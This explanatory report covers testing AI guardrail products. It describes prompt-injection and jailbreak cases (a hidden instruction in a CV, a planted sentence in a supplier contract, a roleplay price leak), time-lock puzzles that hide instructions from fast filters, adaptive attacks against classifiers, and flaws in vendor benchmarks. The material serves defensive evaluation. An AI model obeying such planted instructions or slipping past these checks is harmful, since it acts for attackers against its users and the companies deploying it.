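# Testing AI security products under attack, and whether known weaknesses get exploited

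## AI security products, the attacks they face and how results are measured

AI security products are programs and online services that companies put around an AI system to protect it from misuse. The most common kind is the guardrail, which sits outside the AI model and blocks inputs, outputs or actions it judges unsafe. Vendors also sell guardrails as AI firewalls, and some build them into a gateway, a server that carries all of a company's traffic with AI models. The market is young, but *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a catalogue of more than a hundred products that protect or monitor the data passing through running AI systems. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a narrower directory updated in November 2026, lists 17, including services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare.

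Two claims about these products matter to buyers. The first is that they do worse under attack than in demonstrations. SecureIQLab's *RSA 2026*, a testing laboratory's notes from a trade conference, advises buyers to ask for "the failure cases, not the demo", and Zeltser remarks that the same demo can support several sales pitches. Neither remark comes with measurements, and a laboratory benefits from demand for tests. The second claim is that attackers eventually exploit every discovered vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker could use to break a security rule). Some testers build a version of this into their method. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community project on software security, tells them to "always assume that attackers are aware" of the attacks in the test set. That assumption is sensible for planning, but it doesn't show how often attackers use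 what they know.

### One request, from prompt to email

An employee might ask a company assistant that can search the company's documents and send email to find the delivery dates in a supplier's contract and send them to the warehouse manager. The request, or prompt, goes to a large language model (LLM), the text-generating program at the core of the assistant. The assistant searches the document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes a tool call, a structured instruction for another program, which here contains a recipient, a subject line and a message. The mail program sends the message and returns a confirmation, which is also added to the model's input. The model then writes a closing answer for the employee.

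A guardrail can sit at any of these steps. The documentation for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, lists four inspection points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. The tool response is whatever a tool returns, including the contract passages if a search tool fetches them. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which describes an open-source toolkit, lists five points because it separates retrieved documents from tool calls and adds checks on the course of a whole conversation. Checks on input and output are the most common, according to NVIDIA. In the example, these two checks cover the employee's question and the closing answer but not the contract text or the email, and the email is the step that can do damage outside the conversation.

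A product that supports every inspection point can still leave this gap if nobody switches the checks on. In Foundry, an agent (a model that acts through tools) can have its own guardrail, which fully replaces the one on the underlying model. Microsoft gives an example in which the agent's guardrail looks for violent content only in the user's input and the final output, so nothing scans the tool calls or tool responses. A buyer who tested such an assistant by typing bad requests into the chat window would see the guardrail block them but learn nothing about how it handles the email.

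### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker instead of the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a UK National Cyber Security Centre article by David C, gives the example of an AI assistant that scores CVs for a recruiter. An applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it. The supplier could plant a similar sentence in the contract that the company assistant reads.

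A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot is instructed never to quote a price. A customer asks it to play a salesman in a comic scene, and it names a price in that role. No third party is involved, because the customer typed the attack and the dealer bears the consequences.

Sources disagree on how to use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's own user, and uses "indirect prompt injection" only for planted content. It also uses the term direct prompt injection for cases where a user's instructions override those of the application's designer. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection more narrowly, requiring a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. The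 programmer Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling jailbreaking "prompt injection", and objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an earlier NIST taxonomy had wrongly classed jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection.

The dispute matters in practice because the two attacks enter at different places. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detector within Foundry, checks the user's input for attacks by the user, and checks both the user's input and tool responses for attacks hidden in documents. If a vendor reports that its product blocks 95% of "prompt injections" but tested only jailbreaks typed into a chat window, the figure is little evidence that the product would block an attack hidden in the supplier's contract.

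### What each type of guardrail has to go on

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks and sorts them by technique into rules, trained models and LLMs. For assistants that take actions, the list should also include checks in ordinary program code.

Pattern rules compare text with a list of forbidden words or character sequences. They are fast and predictable, and they work well for things with a fixed format, such as card numbers. They work less well against attacks because they check only the characters. David C warns buyers about this approach in particular, since an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways.

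A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that learns from examples of attacks and harmless text and then gives each new text a score, say from 0 to 1. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on material from simulated agents. Only one could take the user's request as an input. The rest had to score a tool's output without that context, which helps explain why the classifier PIGuard gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated" the maximum score of 1.00. The classifiers' input limits range from 512 to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so an instruction deep in a long contract may never reach the classifier unless the product splits the document and checks each piece.

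OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, such as a business email with plausible requests. Input filters ("AI firewalling") do not usually catch these attacks, because telling such an email from a legitimate one is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI bases these claims on its own experience and publishes no detection rates with them.

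A language model acting as judge can get more of that context. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on two agent benchmarks. Even with the added context, they caught fewer than the best classifier, which caught 82% on one benchmark and 100% on the other. The judges' verdicts also depended on how the question was worded. Liu's question was about actions, and one judge caught only 1% of the injections in a third test set, which tampered with how the assistant answered the user's own question. A judge also costs more to run and has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can write that text to influence both the judge and the assistant.

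Checks in ordinary code can ignore the wording altogether. Microsoft describes one that attaches to each email a list of the people who may know its contents. Suppose Alex's assistant has read one email shared by Alex and Priya and another shared by Alex and Marco. A text drawn from both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The code therefore stops the assistant from sending that text to Marco on its own, however persuasive the instruction to do so. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send the message. David C wants designers to put most of their effort into deterministic safeguards like this. But these safeguards need someone to label the data, and they enforce only the rules someone has written. A check on recipients would stop the supplier's planted sentence from getting the contract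 sent to a stranger, but not from changing the delivery dates in an email to the warehouse manager, who is a legitimate recipient.

Many products combine several types. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* lists five steps that run in a fixed order: a pattern filter, personal-data masking, the customer's own code, a judge for tool results and a judge for user input. A single score for such a product does not show which of the five steps produced the result.

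### Attack success rate and false positive rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and a report has to specify what counts as an attack and what counts as success. If testers pursue ten goals with ten attempts each and 15 attempts work, the rate per attempt is 15%. The rate per goal, counting each goal achieved at least once, could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how the successes are spread across the goals. Results also vary by chance because models do not respond the same way every time. One injection that outside researchers reported to OpenAI worked in half of the trials. Because of this variation, OWASP AI Exchange calls for reproduction rates instead of a single pass or fail.

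Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then produces the harmful result. They separately report the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, whatever the model does next. If 15 of 100 attacks get past a guardrail and the model refuses nine of them, the pass guardrail rate is 15% and the attack success rate is 6%. The model's developer deserves the credit for the difference. A customer who runs the same guardrail in front of a more compliant model should expect an attack success rate closer to 15%.

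The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail wrongly blocks. Lowering the threshold of a classifier or a scoring judge reduces the attack success rate but raises the false positive rate. The illustrative figures below are for a single classifier that receives 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, assuming that every attack it lets through succeeds.

| Block when the score is at least | Attacks blocked | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate |
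|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 of 100 | 40% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 85 of 100 | 15% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97 of 100 | 3% | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |

Every row uses the same classifier. A salesperson who demonstrates it only on attacks can set the threshold at 0.2 and block 97% of them, and the audience will not learn that this setting also blocks 150 harmless requests. Even the middle row's threshold of 0.5 is worse than it looks in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. In a week with 10,000 harmless requests and ten attacks, it would block about 200 harmless requests and eight or nine attacks, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

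Real classifiers can show a steeper trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. On one of Liu's agent benchmarks, PIGuard at its default threshold caught nearly three quarters of the injected outputs and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When the threshold was adjusted to reduce false alarms to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the injections. The strongest classifier in the comparison still caught 82% at the same false-alarm rate. Liu replayed fixed attacks, so all these detection rates are higher than they would be against an attacker who adapted the attack to the particular detector.

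A false positive rate also depends on which harmless material the testers chose. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) gives rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four guardrails on its harmless test data, while Liu found rates from zero to over 90% on tool outputs. The classifier ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of the harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 67% on a second. Even a low rate can stop many tasks when each task has many steps, because a single false alarm is enough to halt one. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs on the first benchmark, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. For the company assistant, a false positive rate measured on chat messages would be a poor guide to how often contract searches fail.

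### Bypasses and software flaws

A bypass is an attack that gets past a guardrail without breaking the software. The program runs as its developers wrote it but misclassifies the text. Security products also have ordinary software flaws, which are mistakes in the program itself.

LiteLLM, a gateway for AI models, lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute dated 8 July, the gateway restricted this code when an administrator tested it but did not apply the same restrictions when the administrator saved it for live use. Someone with the right privileges could therefore run code inside the gateway and expose its secrets without having to fool a language model. Version 1.82.0 fixed the flaw. The developer's own notice rated its severity low, at 2.1 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821*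 rated it 7.2 on an older version of the scale because the attacker gains control of the whole gateway process.

Bypasses can rarely be fixed completely. A vendor can add a rule or retrain a classifier to block one wording of an attack, but other wordings may still work. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches the database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. An LLM receives commands and data together as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be prevented in the same way.

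The two kinds of weakness call for different tests, so OWASP AI Exchange treats conventional penetration testing, which looks for ordinary flaws, as a separate job from AI security testing. The two kinds are also recorded differently. LiteLLM's flaw has a CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities), a list of affected versions and a fix. Anyone can look up later whether attackers used it. A sentence that gets past a classifier usually has no such entry, so the long public records that bear on the claim about eventual exploitation mostly cover ordinary flaws.

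## Theory: why no filter blocks everything, and what repeated attempts do

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, a judgement based on how LLMs read text. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, who had adapted a theorem of mathematical logic to AI. Vassilev says it shows that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against hostile prompts. He had published the argument a month earlier as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

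### From Gödel's theorem to guardrails

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no finite, consistent set of rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. In the 2025 preprint of his article, Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as such a set of rules. A policy divides all possible prompts into acceptable ones, which the system should process, and forbidden ones, which it should block. Attacks arrive as text through the prompt. The main theorem assumes that prompts can be any length and that the system has unlimited computing power. Vassilev also assumes that every decision an AI system makes is a computation, so he can represent all its guardrails as one "checker". The checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

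He first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. An attacker can lengthen any forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it and telling the model to ignore that sentence. The policy also forbids the longer prompt, so there is no longest forbidden prompt, as there would be if there were finitely many.

A short program can print a million copies of the letter A, but printing a million random letters takes a program about as long as the text. Vassilev next picks a large number n and considers the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

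Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement. This program is short because only the part that stores n gets longer as n grows. If n is 1,000,000, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 5,000. If the search succeeded, a program of 5,020 bits would have printed a prompt that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000 bits. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's theorem in 1974.

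Vassilev's conclusion that some forbidden prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from this. The checker fails to prove something about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a rule against the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts whose shortest programs nobody can determine. The search is also a problem because it has to pick out forbidden prompts, and a program that could do this reliably would already be a perfect filter. Searching all possible text would avoid this, but then the result would not be specific to forbidden prompts.

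Real systems limit prompt length, so Vassilev offers another theorem for them. The number of forbidden prompts is then finite, and he considers two cases. In one, every forbidden prompt has a short program that prints it, so the statement about program length is false for all of them and the checker correctly doesn't accept it. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, although it gives no true statement that the checker misses. In the other case, the earlier argument applies, with the same gap. His claim that nobody could test every prompt a modern system accepts is better supported. An alphabet of 30 characters gives more than 10^147 different prompts of just 100 characters, and real systems accept whole books.

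### The filter that blocks everything

Vassilev says in the NIST announcement that some prompt can always potentially defeat any defence around an AI system. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. It is useless, but it is a finite set of guardrails, since it consists of one rule, and no prompt gets past it. Vassilev's definition of alignment does exclude this filter, because an aligned system must also process acceptable prompts, but his proof never uses that requirement. A valid proof would have to use it, because a filter that doesn't have to let anything through can be made secure by blocking everything.

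Even if a theorem of this kind is valid, a buyer can't use it to estimate how often bypasses occur or how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. It would apply equally to a filter that fails once in a hundred attempts and one that fails once in a trillion, though only the first is a serious problem. Vassilev points out that his proof also doesn't give attackers a method for finding a bypass.

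NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed step. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. He also wants developers to update guardrails against what the red teams find, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have, and only measurement can show whether a product has reached that point. Vassilev adds that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it. NIST gives no data for this claim, which is close to saying that attackers eventually exploit every vulnerability.

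### Which rules a filter can enforce perfectly

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) rule out the useless filter by defining a perfect guard as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program returns the correct verdict on every output.

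A perfect guard is a program that always returns the correct verdict, so one exists exactly when the policy is decidable. When the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, an engineer could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search for them, but a ban on programs that would delete a file when run is not. For any program, we can write a new one that first simulates it, without letting it touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when the original program eventually stops. A guard that correctly judged every such program could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier used similar reasoning to argue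 that filtering a model's outputs by their meaning can be undecidable. They also described compositional attacks, in which a user assembles something forbidden from answers that are each permitted.

Actions are easier to police than text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. Microsoft's recipient check works on this principle. But if a permitted message has harmful content, such as false delivery dates sent to the warehouse manager, the monitor still has to judge the text.

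The theorem has limits that matter for real products. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an enormous table of every forbidden text would in principle be a perfect guard. Infinitely many mistakes can also still be rare in practice. For any expected mix of outputs, a guard that passes only outputs on a long enough list of harmless ones will block everything forbidden and wrongly block permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists, but for an undecidable policy no general method can produce one from every set of likely outputs.

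An attacker, however, does not choose from the expected mix. Amer and colleagues put a floor under the average loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss from such an output. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $50,000. The expected loss is then at least 10 cents per use, or $100,000 over a million uses, however well the guard handles ordinary traffic. The theorem doesn't give a value for σ, so testers have to estimate it by attacking the product.

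A perfect guard might also exist but take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that are much faster than the model they protect, as most commercial filters are. In their attack, a harmful instruction is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no such fast filter works. The proof requires a filter to pass harmless prompts with high probability, which rules out one that simply blocks everything. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in the proof are contrived. The result is still a reason to worry about putting a small classifier in front of a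 large model, because the model may be able to interpret text that the classifier cannot.

Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rewriter cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always treats similar prompts similarly. Suppose prompts with a danger score below 0.5 are safe. The rewriter must leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged some prompt that these approach, which scores exactly 0.5. This failure is narrow, since that prompt is only borderline. Proving that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires a further condition, roughly that danger rises steeply beyond the border. The theorem does not cover a rewriter that replaces every prompt with the same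 harmless sentence, but that rewriter is as useless as the filter that blocks everything. The theorem also does not cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, or output filters, so it does not apply to most of the guardrails on sale.

### How small failure rates grow with repeated attempts

None of these theorems is needed to see why a good filter can fail against a persistent attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

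1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares a filter that lets through 1% of attempts with one that lets through 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success, p = 1% | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. A filter that lets through a tenth as many attacks forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which is a real obstacle for a person typing but a much smaller one for a script. If a salesperson demonstrates the weaker filter on 20 attacks, there is an 82% chance that it blocks them all.

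Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time, so sending one blocked prompt 500 times gives the attacker only one chance against the classifier. If a prompt gets through, repeating it can still help, because the model behind the classifier may respond differently each time. Attack goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose the 1% average comes from one goal in ten at which each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while the other nine are impossible. After 500 attempts at each goal, the attacker will almost certainly have achieved only the easy one. The success rate per goal is then about 10%, while the formula with p = 1% predicts 99.3%.

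Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees which prompts the filter blocks can revise each attempt in response, which is called an adaptive attack. If the attacker learns enough from 50 failures to raise the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts is 95%, compared with 63% for an attacker who learns nothing. The defender can learn too, and may suspend the account or update the filter before the hundredth attempt. So a tester cannot calculate the success rate over 500 attempts from the rate for single attempts. The tester has to measure it by letting attackers keep trying, as some competitions with human attackers do.

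### When attacks are rare, most alerts are false

Suspending an attacker's account requires noticing the attack, and the rarity of attacks makes that harder than a product's detection rate suggests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a guardrail detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. The guardrail flags 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the harmless requests:

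95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

About one alert in 106 is a real attack. A security team that spent three minutes on each alert would need about 505 hours to find the 95 attacks. If the guardrail blocked flagged requests automatically, nobody would have to read them, but 9,999 harmless requests would fail.

A better detection rate barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the guardrail caught all 100 attacks, one alert in 101 would be real. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would make nearly half the alerts real, even with detection still at 95%. Where attacks are this rare, a buyer comparing products that detect 95% and 99% of attacks should probably look at their false positive rates first.

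The calculation treats each request separately, which makes the defender's position look worse than it is against a persistent attacker. With these rates, an account that sends 500 attacks triggers about 475 alerts, while an ordinary account with 500 requests triggers about five. A team that counts alerts per account could easily spot the attacker. This works less well if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, or rehearses elsewhere and sends only the prompt that works. The attack rate of one in 10,000 requests is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. The real rate varies from one assistant to another, and buyers rarely know theirs.

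### Stacked filters can share blind spots

Vendors often answer the problem of missed attacks with more layers. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that the pair misses 1%. A third such filter would bring the figure down to 0.1%. This is right only if the filters fail independently, so that an attack which fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the next. The general rule is:

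P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose filter A misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. If filter B misses 10% of those 100, then 10 attacks get past both, as multiplying the two miss rates predicts. But if A and B were trained on the same attacks and both have trouble with instructions that resemble ordinary business email, B might miss 60 of the 100 attacks that A missed and only 40 of the other 900. B would still miss 10% of attacks overall, but the pair would miss 6%, six times the predicted rate. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks could together miss anywhere from none to 10%, depending on how much their failures overlap, so a buyer can't work out the combined rate from their separate scores.

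Some products probably share blind spots. Nearly all of Liu's classifiers worked without the user's request, so they would tend to struggle with the same instructions, those that look suspicious only when compared with that request. Attackers make the overlap worse, because someone who keeps revising an attack until it passes two filters is searching for the cases that both miss. These cases may be easy to find even if they are rare in a random sample. Filters that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses; for example, wording that fools a classifier does not help an email get past Microsoft's recipient check.

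False positives accumulate too. If each of the five steps in Cloudera's sequence wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the sequence would block 4.9% of them. Filters that tend to make the same mistakes would block fewer harmless requests than independent ones, but they would also stop fewer attacks. So a tester has to attack the whole stack with every layer switched on and count the attacks that get through.

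### Testing against an attacker who knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured a full description of how it worked. Engineers now apply this idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to security systems generally. A good cipher relies on a secret key, which its users can change after a leak. A guardrail usually has no equivalent of a key, so if an attacker learns which kinds of wording its classifier misses, the vendor has to retrain or replace the classifier.

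Attackers have several ways to learn how a guardrail works. Vendors publish documentation, and some, like NVIDIA, publish the code. An attacker can often become a customer and practise on a private copy without triggering alerts at the target company. Even if the design is secret, attackers can learn something about it from each prompt the product blocks or passes. When the attackers in a test know nothing about the product, the result therefore depends on both the defence and its secrecy, and the secrecy may not last.

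Secrecy still helps, because it slows attackers down and many will move on to an easier target. A test with fully informed attackers can therefore overstate how often casual ones would succeed. Testing with both informed and uninformed attackers shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. The report needs to specify the attack budget, meaning the attempts, time, computing power and information that the attackers had. A claim that a product blocked 99% of attacks means something quite different if the attackers had a single blind attempt at each goal than if they had 500 attempts and the source code.

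## Fixed test sets: vendor benchmarks and product demonstrations

Most published scores for guardrails come from static tests, which replay a fixed list of attacks written before anyone examined the product. Each attack usually gets one blind attempt. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and vendors often use them to compare their products with rivals.

### How a static test is built and scored

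Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, compared their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and the security company Lakera. They drew 1,018 prompts at random from eight public datasets. The datasets' creators had labelled all 1,018 harmful, but Li and colleagues reviewed each prompt by hand and decided that 852 deserved blocking and 166 were harmless. They sent every prompt to all four products and reduced each reply to "blocked" or "allowed".

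DKnownAI Guard blocked 822 of the 852 attacks. This share, 96.5%, is the detection rate, also called recall. The product also blocked 16 of the 166 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 9.6%. Many vendors combine both kinds of error in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × attacks blocked / (2 × attacks blocked + attacks missed + harmless prompts blocked)

For DKnownAI Guard this gives 1,644 / (1,644 + 30 + 16), or 97.3%. A product that makes no mistakes scores 100%.

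The tester's choice of threshold affects these numbers. Li and colleagues counted any harmful-content rating above zero from Microsoft's Azure service as a block, but counted only high-confidence detections from Lakera. Azure's low threshold raises both its detection rate and its false positive rate, which was the highest of the four at 14.5%.

The winning margins were also small. DKnownAI Guard caught ten more attacks than Lakera's product, a lead of 1.2 percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.9 points. DKnownAI Guard correctly allowed 150 harmless prompts, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails correctly allowed 149.

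### Three vendor tests with three different winners

Two other vendors have published comparisons that include Amazon's and Microsoft's services. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes a test of six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. An undated leaderboard from GuardionAI scores four products on 30 attack categories but gives no sample size. Each cell below shows the share of attacks blocked, followed by the false positive rate.

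| Tester | Tester's own product | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, for DKnownAI | 96.5%, 9.6% | 87.2%, 10.2% | 83.9%, 14.5% |
| Johnston, for Alice | 82.6%, 5.4% | 46.3%, 9.8% | 27.3%, 2.8% |
| GuardionAI | 84.6%, 16.3% | 5.7%, 0.3% | 27.9%, 2.4% |

All three vendors rank their own product first on their headline measure, including GuardionAI, whose *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* describes the company's tests as "independent". Their products don't always have the fewest false positives. Azure blocked fewer harmless prompts than Alice's product, and all three of GuardionAI's rivals blocked fewer than its ModernGuard.

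Bedrock's detection rate ranges from 5.7% to 87.2%, and the settings probably explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues counted a block by any Bedrock filter as a detection, including the filters for hate, violence and insults, and many of their test prompts asked for such content. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks, at medium to medium-high sensitivity. Its attacks also included conversations that escalate gradually and prompts that a program revises after each reply, so the test wasn't entirely static. Alice's summary doesn't include the settings, but Bedrock's F1 in that test was 38.2% in French and 1.1% in Chinese, so language clearly mattered. Vendors also update their products between tests. Because the tests differ in so many ways, a buyer can't tell from the three scores how well Bedrock would protect a particular assistant.

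F1 is also a problem because it depends on the share of prompts that are attacks. GuardionAI's published rates imply that more than half of its test inputs were attacks. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, and every product kept its detection and false positive rates from the leaderboard, Bedrock would have the highest F1 of the four, at 2.8%, and ModernGuard would drop from first to third, at 1.0%. Bedrock would still miss 94% of the attacks, so the top F1 wouldn't make it a good choice. An F1 ranking from a test set full of attacks may not hold on ordinary traffic, so a buyer needs both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

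### Thresholds tuned to the test

A vendor can also improve its benchmark results by choosing a different threshold for each dataset. Suppose a classifier gives the attacks in dataset A scores above 0.8 and the harmless prompts scores up to 0.6. In dataset B, attacks score between 0.4 and 0.6 and harmless prompts score below 0.3. A tester who sets the threshold at 0.7 for A and 0.35 for B can report perfect results on both. A customer usually has to pick one threshold, because real inputs aren't labeled by dataset. At 0.7 the classifier would miss every attack like those in B, and at 0.35 it would block many harmless prompts like those in A.

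In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their company's detector on 16 public datasets with 12,111 prompts in total, using a single threshold chosen to block about 1% of harmless prompts overall. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers, the detector's F1 was 80.2%, below a rival's published 88.0%. When they re-tuned the threshold on BIPIA to match the rival's false positive rate, F1 rose to 91.9%, so whether the detector ranked above or below the rival depended on the threshold. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same prompts used for scoring slightly overstates the result. Both of the detector's F1 scores are also rough because the BIPIA sample had only 125 prompts.

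A score can also flatter a product when the vendor doesn't disclose the threshold it used or the resulting false positive rate. Across all 16 datasets, Gate AI's F1 was 97.4% when it blocked 1% of harmless prompts and 98.7% when it blocked 4.2%. If a vendor published only the higher F1, buyers wouldn't know that this setting blocked about four times as many harmless prompts.

Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), the company's announcement of the test, applies this criticism to Lakera. Lakera advertises a false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%, based on an internal benchmark and on tuning for each customer. Academic papers had reported rates of 12.4% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and 17.4% on harmless prompts from another collection. These figures measure different things, and a buyer would need to know whether the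 advertised rate applies before or after tuning. Constellation Network sells a competing product, and it too ranks its own product first on eight of the 16 datasets. It took its rivals' scores from published work instead of testing their products itself.

### When test data resembles training data

Developers train classifiers on public collections of attacks, and testers use the same collections. Commonly, the tester pools several datasets, trains the classifier on four fifths of the prompts and tests it on the rest. Each dataset therefore supplies both training and test prompts, although no single prompt is used for both.

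In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured how much this matters with 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. Fomin trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an LLM as it read each prompt. Under the usual procedure, the classifier scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin repeatedly left one dataset out of the training and tested the classifier on that dataset, the figure fell to 91.2%.

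The classifier had partly learned to recognise datasets. For this test, Fomin had merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contained only attacks and five only harmless text, including one of business emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier can learn that anything laid out like an Enron email is harmless without learning much about attacks. Another classifier Fomin trained identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

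Liu found the same problem in PIGuard. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, and it ranked first of fifteen detectors on that benchmark, catching 95.1% of injections with 1% false positives. On one of the agent benchmarks, it caught 2.1%. Removing duplicates wouldn't have exposed the problem, because none of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test were in the training data.

A further comparison suggests that familiar layout helped PIGuard more than familiar wording. Its training data also contained 53 of 62 attacks from another collection, but as short standalone prompts. Liu planted all 62 in simulated tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing an attack it hadn't.

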